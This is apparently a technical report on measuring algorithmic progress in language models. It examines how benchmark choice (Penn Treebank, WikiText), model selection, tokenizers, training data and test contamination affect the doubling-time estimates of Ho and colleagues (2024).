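# How the choice of benchmarks and models affects estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

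## What an estimate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Developers can improve a model by using more computation for training, or by using the same computation better, through improved architectures, training procedures or data. An estimate of algorithmic progress is meant to isolate the second effect. It is usually given as a doubling time, the time in which better methods improve performance as much as doubling the computation would. With a doubling time of 8 months, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.83 each year.

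Estimating algorithmic progress requires comparing models. Researchers record each published model's training computation, release date and score on some test, then work out how much less computation newer models need to reach the same score. Forecasts and policy documents use these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, reports that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. It compares this with the training computation of the most compute-intensive models, which grows by a factor of about 5 a year.

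A much-cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed around 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, using scores on three standard test texts: Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about 8 months for the required computation, but the central estimates and uncertainty ranges differ between the two versions, so any number cited from this work should specify the version.

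### Loss, perplexity and training compute

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single bytes. A fixed rule called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 5%, its log loss at that position is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. The loss on a test text, also called cross-entropy, is the average log loss over all the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. A model would get that score if it always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

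Loss and perplexity are both calculated per token, so they depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens, and a model gives the whole text the same probability as before. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.5, and the perplexity would fall from 20 to 12, although the predictions are no better. Bits per byte avoids this problem because it is the total log loss on the text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for any tokenizer.

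Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D training tokens, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND. This gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a more detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got 5.76 × 10²³. They then used the same amount of compute to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Getting a better result from equal compute is algorithmic progress, and most of this improvement came from a different split between parameters and data.

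### How loss depends on parameters and data

Hoffmann and colleagues based that split on more than 400 training runs, and they summarised the runs in a formula, or scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of parameters or data can remove because natural text isn't perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data. The scaling exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. With a = 0.08, for example, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^a by only about 5%.

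The formula also determines how loss falls with compute. A developer with a budget C wants the N and D that minimise L while keeping 6ND equal to C. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data gains as much as it loses, which happens when a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. Putting that condition back into the formula shows that the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C to the power −ab/(a+b). Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, derive this for success rates on mathematics problems and credit Gadre and colleagues with the same result for loss. The compute exponent is always smaller than both a and b, and when the two are equal it is half of either. (If a developer scales parameters and data in a fixed ratio instead of re-optimising, it sinks to half of the smaller one.)

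*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, challenges the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their fit. This matters less for Ho and colleagues, because they borrowed the form of the equation but estimated all the constants themselves.

### Adding calendar time

To get from scaling to progress, Ho and colleagues let both terms shrink with the calendar as well:

L = (A/N^a)·e^(−p·t) + (B/D^b)·e^(−q·t)

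Here t is the publication date, measured in years from a reference year, and p and q are the year terms. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in their main model because their data gave poor estimates of it. In the published version, including E shortened the doubling time from 6.1 to 5.4 months. A and B have separate values for each of the three test texts, while the exponents and year terms are the same for all of them.

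According to this formula, a model released t years after the reference year performs like a reference-year model with N·e^((p/a)·t) parameters and D·e^((q/b)·t) tokens. These are its effective parameters and effective data. Since compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, the growth rates add up, and effective compute grows through better methods alone at the rate

g = p/a + q/b

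per year. The yearly factor is e^g, and the doubling time in months is 12·ln(2)/g.

In the published version, the year terms are −0.001 for parameters and 0.038 for data, and the corresponding exponents are 0.083 and 0.030. Dividing each year term by its exponent gives −0.01 for parameters and 1.27 for data. Their sum, g, is about 1.25, which means a factor of 3.5 a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months. The preprint's values (year terms 0.004 and 0.036, exponents 0.068 and 0.040) give a factor of 2.6 a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. These results are close to the reported medians but don't match them exactly, because Ho and colleagues took their medians over many refits on resampled data.

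The published numbers do not reliably show how much progress came from using parameters better and how much from using data better. Read literally, they mean that the field got no better at using parameters and much better at using data, but Ho and colleagues found neither year term statistically significant at the 5% level, and refits that attribute more of the progress to data attribute less to parameters. A later explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation where most of the team worked, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the parameter side, while the overall compute figure stayed much more stable. The fit also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, so algorithmic progress in this sense includes both.

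The estimate is also fragile because it involves dividing by b. In the published version, the 90% interval for b runs from 0.020 to 0.050. Raising b across that range while holding the other three values fixed lowers the yearly factor from 6.6 to 2.1. This is our own calculation, and it somewhat exaggerates the effect, since the parameters move together in the actual refits. The estimate therefore depends as much on getting the scaling exponents right as on the year terms, and researchers dispute whether data of this kind can recover those exponents.

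The equation also assumes that progress runs at one constant exponential rate, whatever the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) raises the possibility that the trend such fits attribute to time comes more from growing compute budgets.

### The results in both versions

Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures for the equation, including some with separate exponents for each test text and some with exponents that changed over time. They compared the structures by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all the language models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for each model. They preferred the structure described above, but also pooled the doubling times from different structures to show how much the estimate depends on which one is used.

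| Result | Preprint (March 2024) | Published version (NeurIPS 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, preferred model | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| The same as a yearly factor | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Doubling time, pooled across models | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5, given as a 95% interval in the results section) |
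| The same as a yearly factor | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Share of performance gains due to scaling up compute | 60–95% | 60–95% |

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network architecture that most later language models build on.

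Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to correcting errors they found when they rechecked the data and to pooling the fits differently. The preprint pooled the ten fits that did best in cross-validation, which could include several variants of one structure, whereas the published version takes the best variant of each structure.

The published version labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval in its results section but a 90% interval in its abstract and an appendix. The 90% label looks right. A footnote gives wider ranges, 0.9 to 24.6 months for the pooled estimate and 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred model, and the latter nearly matches the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles reported elsewhere in the appendices. If the footnote does give the 95% intervals, the revision changed the preferred model's interval from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8, which nearly halved the lower bound,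 corresponding to the fastest progress, and barely changed the upper one. A figure legend also swaps the two medians, 6.1 and 7.5 months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which fits the preprint's interval, which converts to 1.8 to 6.3 times. The wider interval in the published version's footnote reaches 32 times a year. Ho and colleagues are reasonably sceptical of the fast end, but the data do not exclude it. Epoch AI's explainer now gives the result as 3 times a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated on updated data.

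Small differences in doubling time also compound into large differences in total gain. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400 times, 7.5 months gives about 22,000 and 6.1 months gives about 210,000. Both versions compare the middle figure, 22,000, with roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and note that they observe no gain as large as 10,000 times in their dataset.

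### Turning perplexity errors into compute errors

Test scores are never perfectly comparable. Research teams prepare the same text differently or use different tokenizers, which shifts perplexity by some percentage regardless of the model's quality. The effect on an estimate of progress depends on how much compute it would take to change perplexity by that percentage.

If loss falls with compute C as C^(−k), a model with loss L₁ needs (L₁/L₂)^(1/k) times as much compute to reach a lower loss L₂. In both versions, Ho and colleagues state that their fitted loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), so k = 0.05. Lowering a model's perplexity by 10%, from 20.1 to 18.1, lowers its loss from 3 to 2.895. This takes (3/2.895)^20, or about 2, times as much compute, so a 10% error in perplexity changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 2.

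The fitted parameters give a larger factor. By the formula ab/(a+b), the preprint's exponents of 0.068 and 0.040 give k = 0.025, and the same 10% is then worth about 4 times the compute. The published exponents give k = 0.022 and a factor of about 5. Ho and colleagues do not report these values, which were calculated for this report. But a value of 1/20, or 0.05, is hard to reconcile with their equation, in which the compute exponent has to be smaller than both a and b, because b is only 0.040 in the preprint and 0.030 in the published version. The 1/20 may be a rough average of the two exponents. It matches the compute exponent of 0.050 that the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) lists from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), but in that earlier work the exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095,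 both well above 0.050.

Ho and colleagues write in the preprint that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which allows a rough check of k. At the preprint's rate of 2.7 times a year and a loss of 3, the predicted reduction is 13% for k = 0.05 and 7% for k = 0.025. The stated figure falls in between, so a fair working rule seems to be that a 10% difference in perplexity corresponds to 2 to 4 times the compute. For small errors near a loss of 3, each 1% error in perplexity corresponds to an error of about 7% to 14% in compute.

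The rule depends on the loss. The same 10% corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 in compute at loss 4 and 3 to 9 at loss 2, so measurement errors matter more as models improve. Steeper exponents would shrink these factors. Ho and colleagues put the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues at around 0.3. If a and b both had that value, k would be 0.15 and the 10% would correspond to a factor of only about 1.3, or somewhat more with an irreducible loss in the formula. Around 80% of the models with known compute in Ho and colleagues' dataset lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range where the steep and shallow curves look much alike.

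An error that affects every model equally barely changes the estimate, because the constants A and B mostly absorb it. Errors that change over time matter more. If newer models had a 10% perplexity advantage for some reason unrelated to their quality, the total gain would look 2 to 4 times too large. Over nine years that is tolerable, since a measured rate of 3.0 times a year should have been 2.6 to 2.8. Between two models released two years apart, the same error would multiply the yearly factor by 1.4 to 2, which could account for most of the apparent progress.

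### The test and the models

Every dataset used to estimate algorithmic progress needs each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability, according to Epoch AI's explainer. Researchers look up or estimate the compute and dates, with varying success. The two design choices are which test to use to measure capability and which models to include.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines algorithmic progress as Ho and colleagues do, but it uses different models and replaces perplexity with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. With both changes, its central estimate is a factor of about 6 per year, double the pooled estimate of 3.0 in Ho and colleagues' published version.

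The choice of models affects the estimate even when the benchmark stays the same. In an appendix to the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated progress without the scaling law, by tracking how much compute later models used to reach a perplexity similar to that of a well-known reference model. The doubling time for compute efficiency was 5.9 months (a factor of 4.1 per year) with GPT-2 as the reference, and 14.9 months (a factor of 1.7 per year) with Megatron-LM, another large model from 2019.

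## Choosing the test text: Penn Treebank and WikiText

Estimating progress since 2012 requires a test text that researchers were already using then, and very few texts qualify. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues explain that they chose Penn Treebank and the two WikiText corpora because researchers have evaluated language models on them for many years, so old and new models can be compared. The resulting estimate covers only progress on newspaper articles from 1989 and well-edited Wikipedia articles.

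### The three corpora

Penn Treebank, in the form used here, consists of Wall Street Journal articles. Most language-modelling papers use a version that Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reports that Mikolov's team put every word in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. They replaced every other word with the same "unknown" token, which makes up 4.8% of the text. A model therefore gets full credit for predicting that some rare word comes next, without having to identify it.

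Merity and colleagues considered this unrealistic and built WikiText as a replacement. They took the 28,595 Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", dropped sections that were mostly lists, and replaced mathematical formulas with a placeholder. They kept capital letters, punctuation and numbers, and treated a word as unknown only if it occurred fewer than three times. The training set of the larger corpus, WikiText-103, contains nearly all of these articles, and that of the smaller one, WikiText-2, contains 600.

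| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of tokens replaced by "unknown" | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Typical vocabulary according to Ho and colleagues | 10,000 | 22,000 | 268,000 |

The WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 test sets contain the same 60 articles and differ only in vocabulary. Many words marked "unknown" in WikiText-2 appear in full in WikiText-103, so scores on the two are not interchangeable.

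The vocabulary sizes that Ho and colleagues give match the original paper for Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 but not for WikiText-2. They list 22,000 words for WikiText-2, but its vocabulary has about 33,000. It is unclear where the lower number comes from. The discrepancy has little effect on their results because their main equation doesn't include vocabulary size.

Even the reported length of Penn Treebank varies between sources. Salesforce's WikiText dataset page lists 887,521 training tokens for Penn Treebank, about 42,000 fewer than in the paper. The difference is probably the end-of-line markers, which the paper counts as tokens. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so including these markers changes the score somewhat.

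### What old tests offer and what they leave out

Merity and colleagues list Penn Treebank results going back to 2012, when a recurrent network (the main type of language model before the transformer) reached a perplexity of 124.7. In 2014, an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, reached 82.7 with 20 million parameters. Their own model reached 70.9 in 2016 with 21 million. The last two models were trained on the same 929,590 tokens and were almost the same size, so nearly all of the improvement between them came from better methods. If loss falls as C^(−1/20), where C is compute, getting the same improvement without better methods would have taken about twice the compute.

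No newer test allows this kind of comparison for those years. WikiText only appeared in September 2016, so papers published before then could not report scores on it. The first four years or so of the series therefore rely on Penn Treebank scores, except where someone later tested an old model on WikiText.

Both corpora leave out much of what people now use language models for. Neither contains code or chat-style dialogue, and the usual version of Penn Treebank could not represent code because it has no punctuation. WikiText replaces mathematics with placeholders. Its test articles average about 4,100 tokens, so they cannot test how well a model uses a 100,000-token document. Reasoning ability affects the score only to the extent that it helps a model predict the next word of an article.

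This probably makes recent progress look slower than it has been on the tasks developers care about. A developer who replaces some encyclopedic text in the training data with code may get a more useful model that predicts Wikipedia slightly worse. That would appear in the fit as a loss of efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a higher rate of progress using scores from many benchmarks, which is consistent with this, but it also uses different models.

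### One rate of progress or three

The same kind of model gets different scores on different texts. Merity and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter LSTM design with the same settings on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, and got a perplexity of 80.6 on the first and 100.9 on the second. Treating these scores as comparable would make the WikiText-2 model look 2.7 times less efficient by the 1/20 rule, even though it had more than twice as much training text.

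Ho and colleagues' preferred equation, model 7, avoids this by using separate constants A and B for each text. The rate of progress then comes from how scores on each text change over time, and the shared year terms combine the three trends into one.

In the published version, the fitted data term for a given date and dataset size is about 21% higher on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-103, and about 18% higher on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103 (the 90% intervals for both differences just include zero). WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, so harder prose can't explain the second difference. The constants also reflect differences in vocabulary and any other differences between the models people test on WikiText-2 and those they test on WikiText-103.

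Model 10 also gives each text its own year terms, which allows three different rates of progress. In the preprint, the two models had practically the same cross-validation error, 0.0486 for model 7 and 0.0485 for model 10. The published version uses corrected data, and its lowest errors are 0.0468 for model 7 and 0.0422 for model 10. Ho and colleagues still say the two perform about equally well. They prefer model 7 because it has fewer parameters (two fewer by their count, four fewer by their equations) and because a single rate is easier to interpret.

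The gap may be more important than the paper suggests. Removing progress over time from model 7, so that only parameters and data matter, raises its error from 0.0468 to 0.0629. Letting the rate of progress differ between texts lowers the error by more than a quarter of that amount. Of the 15 structures in the published comparison, model 7 has the eleventh-lowest error, and all five structures that let a year term vary by text do better. However, in three of those five, the year terms also have to account for differences in difficulty between the texts, because A and B are shared across texts. Model 10's advantage also disappears under the two strongest settings of the penalty on large parameters, and the paper gives no standard errors for any of these differences.

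Neither version reports the three rates separately, but the code and data are public, so a reader could refit model 10 to get them. Without those rates, the headline figure is best read as an average over three texts, and progress may have been quite uneven across them.

### Training on the benchmark or on web text

Early developers usually trained a model on the benchmark's own training set and tested it on the held-out part. Later developers trained on large collections of web text and used the benchmark only as a test. The two kinds of score are not equivalent, because a model trained on WikiText-103 learns only from good Wikipedia articles in exactly the format of the test, while a web-trained model has to learn many other kinds of text with the same parameters. This change in training data could make newer models look worse for the compute they used, which would hide some algorithmic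 progress.

In both versions, Ho and colleagues expect the effect to be minor because, they write, most models in their dataset were trained on web text. But the dataset contains 127 non-transformers, mostly recurrent networks, and 103 transformers. Researchers generally trained recurrent networks on the benchmark itself, so even if every transformer had learned from web text, web-trained models would make up only about 45% of the dataset. The vocabulary sizes are further evidence against the claim. The typical vocabulary for WikiText-103 is 268,000 tokens, which is the corpus's own word list, while web-trained models usually have their own, smaller vocabularies (GPT-2's has about 50,000 tokens).

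The published version also includes a direct count that the preprint lacks. The team checked whether each model had trained on the benchmark's training set, its test set, or both:

- About 85% had trained on the training set but not the test set.
- About 2% had trained on neither.
- The remaining 13% or so had trained on both.

Developers may have trained some of the 85% on web text first and then fine-tuned them on the benchmark. But the count, together with the architectures and vocabularies, suggests that the statement is wrong and that benchmark-trained models make up most of the dataset.

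A refit supports the conclusion that the effect is minor better than the argument for it does. When Ho and colleagues refitted model 7 to the 85% alone, they got a doubling time of 5.7 months, against 6.1 for the full dataset, or a factor of 4.3 a year instead of 3.9. The 90% interval widened to between 1.7 and 12.6 months, and its fast end corresponds to a factor of more than 130 a year, up from 12. So mixing the two kinds of training seems to have little effect on the central estimate, though the refit is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

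Because of the dataset's composition, the estimate mostly describes how researchers got better at training on small, fixed corpora. Penn Treebank, for example, has fewer than a million words of training text. Applying the estimated rate to models trained on trillions of tokens of web text is an extrapolation.

There is also a statistical problem, which Ho and colleagues do not discuss. They measure D by the size of the training dataset, so all models trained only on Penn Treebank have the same D, as do all models trained only on the same WikiText corpus. Each test text also has its own B. For these models, B/D^b is therefore a single number per text, and the fit cannot separate the effects of B and the exponent b. Information about b has to come from the minority of models with other training data, or from the penalty term, which discourages the constants from differing between texts. In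 the refit, the 90% interval for b widened from 0.020–0.050 to 0.015–0.060. Since calculating the yearly rate involves dividing by b, this may explain why the fast end of the rate's interval moved so far.

### Wikipedia in the training data

Web-trained models also differ in whether their training data include Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They report that including Wikipedia and other high-quality data in a training set of fixed size cut the model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

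That lowers the loss from 2.11 to 1.72. By the 1/20 rule, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by (2.11/1.72)^20, or about 60. The conversion is very uncertain for a change this large. The factor would be about 3,600 with k = 0.025, the value implied by the preprint's fitted exponents, and about 4 with exponents as steep as those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Even a factor of 4 equals about a year of progress at the published rate.

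The perplexities come from *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a training corpus that combines Wikipedia, books, academic papers and code with web text. The researchers trained models on the Pile, on CC-100 (a filtered collection of web pages) and on raw pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They cut each dataset to about 40 GB and removed text that overlapped with the tests. The figures are correct, but they do not isolate the effect of adding Wikipedia, because the datasets also differed in other ways.

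| Training data | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 (English) | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On this test, the Pile and CC-100 come out about equal: CC-100 has the better perplexity and the Pile has very slightly better accuracy. So a change in training data that looks like a 60-fold saving in compute on WikiText makes almost no difference on LAMBADA. Most of the gain seems to come from training text that resembles the test text. (Raw Common Crawl is worse on both tests, so filtering the web pages does appear to help more generally.)

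The resulting bias in the main estimate is probably small. Early models trained on WikiText learned from Wikipedia text. Some of the first web-trained models, including GPT-2, excluded Wikipedia, but most later ones included it. Ho and colleagues therefore expect a few models from the transition years to have unusually poor scores, causing a temporary dip rather than a steady drift.

The bias is more serious when one of those models is the reference point. The preprint's direct comparisons gave a much faster rate of progress with GPT-2 as the reference than with Megatron-LM, and the difference compounds to a factor of about 30 from 2019 to 2023. By the 1/20 rule, the lack of Wikipedia in the reference model's training data could alone produce a gap that large, but each comparison includes only a handful of models, so chance may explain much of it. The published version no longer uses GPT-2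 as a reference and gives doubling times of 11.7 months with Megatron-LM and 16.6 months with ALiBi, a later transformer.

### Test articles in the training data

A model whose training data includes Wikipedia may have been trained on WikiText's 60 test articles, which a full copy of Wikipedia would normally contain. This overlap, called contamination, lowers perplexity because the model can partly recall the text instead of predicting it. The Pile experiment removed such overlaps, but ordinary training runs often don't.

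*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which near-duplicates of test documents in the training data lowered perplexity on those documents by several points. At the scores of recent models, a fall in perplexity from 12 to 10 would be equivalent to using 4 to 5 times the compute by the 1/20 rule. Contamination also mainly affects newer models, so it would tend to exaggerate progress. But the refit to the 85% leaves out every model known to have trained on the test set, and its central estimate of progress was slightly faster than the original, so there is no sign that contamination inflates the headline figure, at least among models up to 2023.

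Paloma is a collection of test texts with a procedure for preventing contamination. Magnusson and colleagues compare each paragraph of the training data with the paragraphs of the test texts. A compact lookup table makes this feasible for trillions of tokens. They ignore paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens, which could match by chance, and skip code, where short lines often repeat. If any paragraph matches, they delete the whole training document. Across six common training corpora, this removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of documents, with the highest rate in the Pile.

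The procedure has two limits for a historical series. It only finds exact matches, so it would presumably miss an ordinary copy of a Wall Street Journal article, because the test version is in lower case and has no punctuation. More importantly, it has to run before training. For models that are already published, a researcher can only check the training data, if the developer has disclosed them, and mark or exclude the affected scores.

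### Testing on many kinds of text

Paloma also addresses the narrowness of the old tests. It covers 546 domains from 16 sources, including web pages, academic papers, Reddit communities and programming languages. WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank are two of the sources. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models that differed only in their training corpus, each with 1 billion parameters and about 150 billion tokens of training text.

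The results show that a model's score on one text can be a poor guide to its score on another. A model trained only on C4, a filtered web corpus, had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of arXiv papers, which contains a lot of LaTeX code, but 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers prepared differently. Such extreme gaps appeared in models trained only on web pages. Models also trained on curated sources such as books, papers and code had much more consistent scores.

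How quickly loss falls on each text is more relevant to estimates of progress. For each domain, Magnusson and colleagues measured the slope of log loss against log training tokens, which is in effect a scaling exponent. The most improved domain typically improved 1.6 times as fast as the least improved one, or 1.9 times as fast if two models that got worse on dozens of domains are excluded. When they compared models of different sizes instead, the ratio was about 2.

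Differences of this size would affect the conversion of perplexity into compute. If the exponent is twice as large on one text as on another, the same improvement in loss corresponds to 2 times the compute on the first text and 4 times on the second. Ho and colleagues assume the same exponents for Penn Treebank and WikiText in their preferred equation. This may be reasonable because news and encyclopedia articles are fairly similar, but a researcher who adds code or online discussions to the test should let the exponents differ.

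Paloma cannot replace the old tests for the years before about 2018, since almost nobody has run models from that period on it. But because it includes both WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank, researchers can score new models on the old texts and on hundreds of others. If progress on the two old texts matched progress on the rest, researchers would have more reason to trust the historical series as a measure of language modelling in general.

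## Making perplexity comparable across tokenizers and test settings

Two perplexities measured on the same 60 Wikipedia articles may not be comparable. Developers split the text into different units, handle rare words differently, and let the model see more or less of the preceding text, and each choice shifts the score. Some of these choices have changed since 2012, so part of the measured progress may come from changes in how researchers run the test. Differences in units can cause the largest error, which is also the easiest to correct.

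### Converting between tokens, words and bytes

Most current models use tokenizers that keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. The extra tokens lower the perplexity, so scores have to be converted to a common unit. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) derives the conversion from the total log loss on the text, which is the same regardless of the unit.

With a loss of L per token, r tokens per word and w bytes per word, the conversions are:

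word perplexity = e^(r·L) = (perplexity per token)^r

bits per byte = r·L / (w·ln 2)

Suppose a word-piece model has a perplexity of 12 and its tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word, while an older word-level model has a perplexity of 20. The words average 5.5 bytes.

| | Word-piece model | Word-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 12 | 20 |
| Loss per token | 2.48 | 3.00 |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 1 |
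| Loss per word | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| Perplexity per word | 25.3 | 20 |
| Bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The word-piece model is worse than the word-level model, although its per-token score looks much better. Under the 1/20 rule, loss falls as the twentieth root of compute, so the raw scores imply that the word-level model would need 42 times as much compute to match the word-piece model. After conversion, the word-piece model is behind by a factor of 4.5 in compute. The total error is a factor of 1.3^20, or about 190. With exponents as steep as those of Hoffmann and colleagues, the error would still be a factor of about 6.

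*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends bits per byte, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word, all of which avoid the problem. (Its first formula for bits per byte has a stray minus sign, but the second is correct.) On a fixed test text, all three rank models identically because the word and byte counts are the same for every model. Bits per byte is the usual choice when some models read bytes directly. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it on a validation set of 18,523 documents that includes WikiText-103. Perplexity per word is more convenient for a historical series because most older scores already use it.

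Converting a published score is easy, because a researcher only has to run the tokenizer over the test file and count the tokens, without running the model. It is harder to find out whether the paper has already done the conversion. *Mukayese* (2022), a collection of Turkish language benchmarks, credits the Megatron-LM paper with the rule that the divisor should always be the original number of tokens, whatever the tokenizer. Converting a score that already follows this rule would make the model look far worse than it is.

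Comparing loss per word also requires a fixed definition of "word". WikiText counts each punctuation mark as a separate token, whereas splitting ordinary text at spaces attaches punctuation to the neighbouring word. If one WikiText token in eight were punctuation, splitting at spaces would give an eighth fewer words and raise the loss per word by 14%. By the 1/20 rule, that is equivalent to a factor of 14 in compute. The safe choice is to use the test file's own count, which is 245,569 tokens for WikiText.

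End-of-line markers raise the same issue on Penn Treebank, where they probably explain the gap between the two reported lengths of the training set. If a model could predict the markers perfectly, leaving them out would raise its average loss by 4.7%, equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in compute. The real effect is probably smaller, because the usual version of the corpus has no full stops, which makes the markers harder to predict.

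### Unknown words and closed vocabularies

The conversion only works if both models had to predict the same text. This condition isn't met when the models have different closed vocabularies (fixed word lists). *CoTK* (2020), a paper on a toolkit for evaluating text generation, explains that a word one model has to identify may count as "unknown" for the other.

To correct for this, the toolkit divides the probability of "unknown" equally among all the rare words it could stand for. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 80 on WikiText-2, where 2.6% of tokens are unknown. Converting its score to the vocabulary of WikiText-103 would mean dividing that probability among about 234,000 additional words. The loss on each unknown token would rise by ln(234,000), or 12.4. This adds 0.32 to the average loss and raises the perplexity from 80 to 110, which is equivalent to a factor of about 4 in compute.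 However, equal division penalizes the model too heavily, because a good model would assign higher probabilities to the more likely rare words.

A cleaner solution is to use only open-vocabulary models, which can spell out any word. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) treats this as essential for a fair comparison, since other models can "cheat" by predicting the unknown token. In *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere*, Mielke and Eisner (2018) reject the usual version of Penn Treebank for testing such models because it no longer contains the rare words. They use WikiText-2 instead and report bits per character.

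Researchers can't apply this advice to a historical series, because most of its early models have closed vocabularies. Word-level models tested on the same corpus normally share a vocabulary, so their scores remain comparable with each other. A word-piece model trained on web text is harder to compare with them. If it is tested on the benchmark file, it has to predict the unknown-word marker, which it rarely saw in training. If it is tested on the original text, it has to spell out words for which the older models only had to predict the marker. In both cases the newer model looks worse than it should, which hides some progress.

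The size of this error depends on the corpus. Suppose that spelling out a rare word adds 10 more to the log loss than predicting the marker does. The average loss would then rise by 0.48 on Penn Treebank, where 4.8% of tokens are unknown, and by 0.04 on WikiText-103, where 0.4% are. For a model with a loss of 3, these increases correspond to factors of about 20 and 1.3 in compute. WikiText-103 is therefore much better than Penn Treebank for linking old and new models.

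### Several tokenizations of the same string

Word pieces also allow the same string to be tokenized in several ways, a problem that word-level models don't have. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, where the string "cab" can be one token, ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. The string's true probability under a model is the sum of the probabilities of these versions. Standard evaluations count only the version that the tokenizer produces, so they slightly underestimate the probability that word-piece models give to text.

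The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so an exact sum is impractical. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling. They split the text into blocks, roughly words, and used the language model to choose among each block's possible tokenizations. They drew 30 tokenizations of each 800-token sequence and weighted them to correct for the way they were chosen.

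Summing over possible tokenizations lowered the loss of a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles from 1.1076 to 1.1026 bits per character, or 0.45%. The reduction was 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. The reduction on Wikipedia was small because about 90% of the blocks had more than a 99.9% chance of getting their standard tokenization. The exceptions were mostly rare, complex words such as "temnospondyls".

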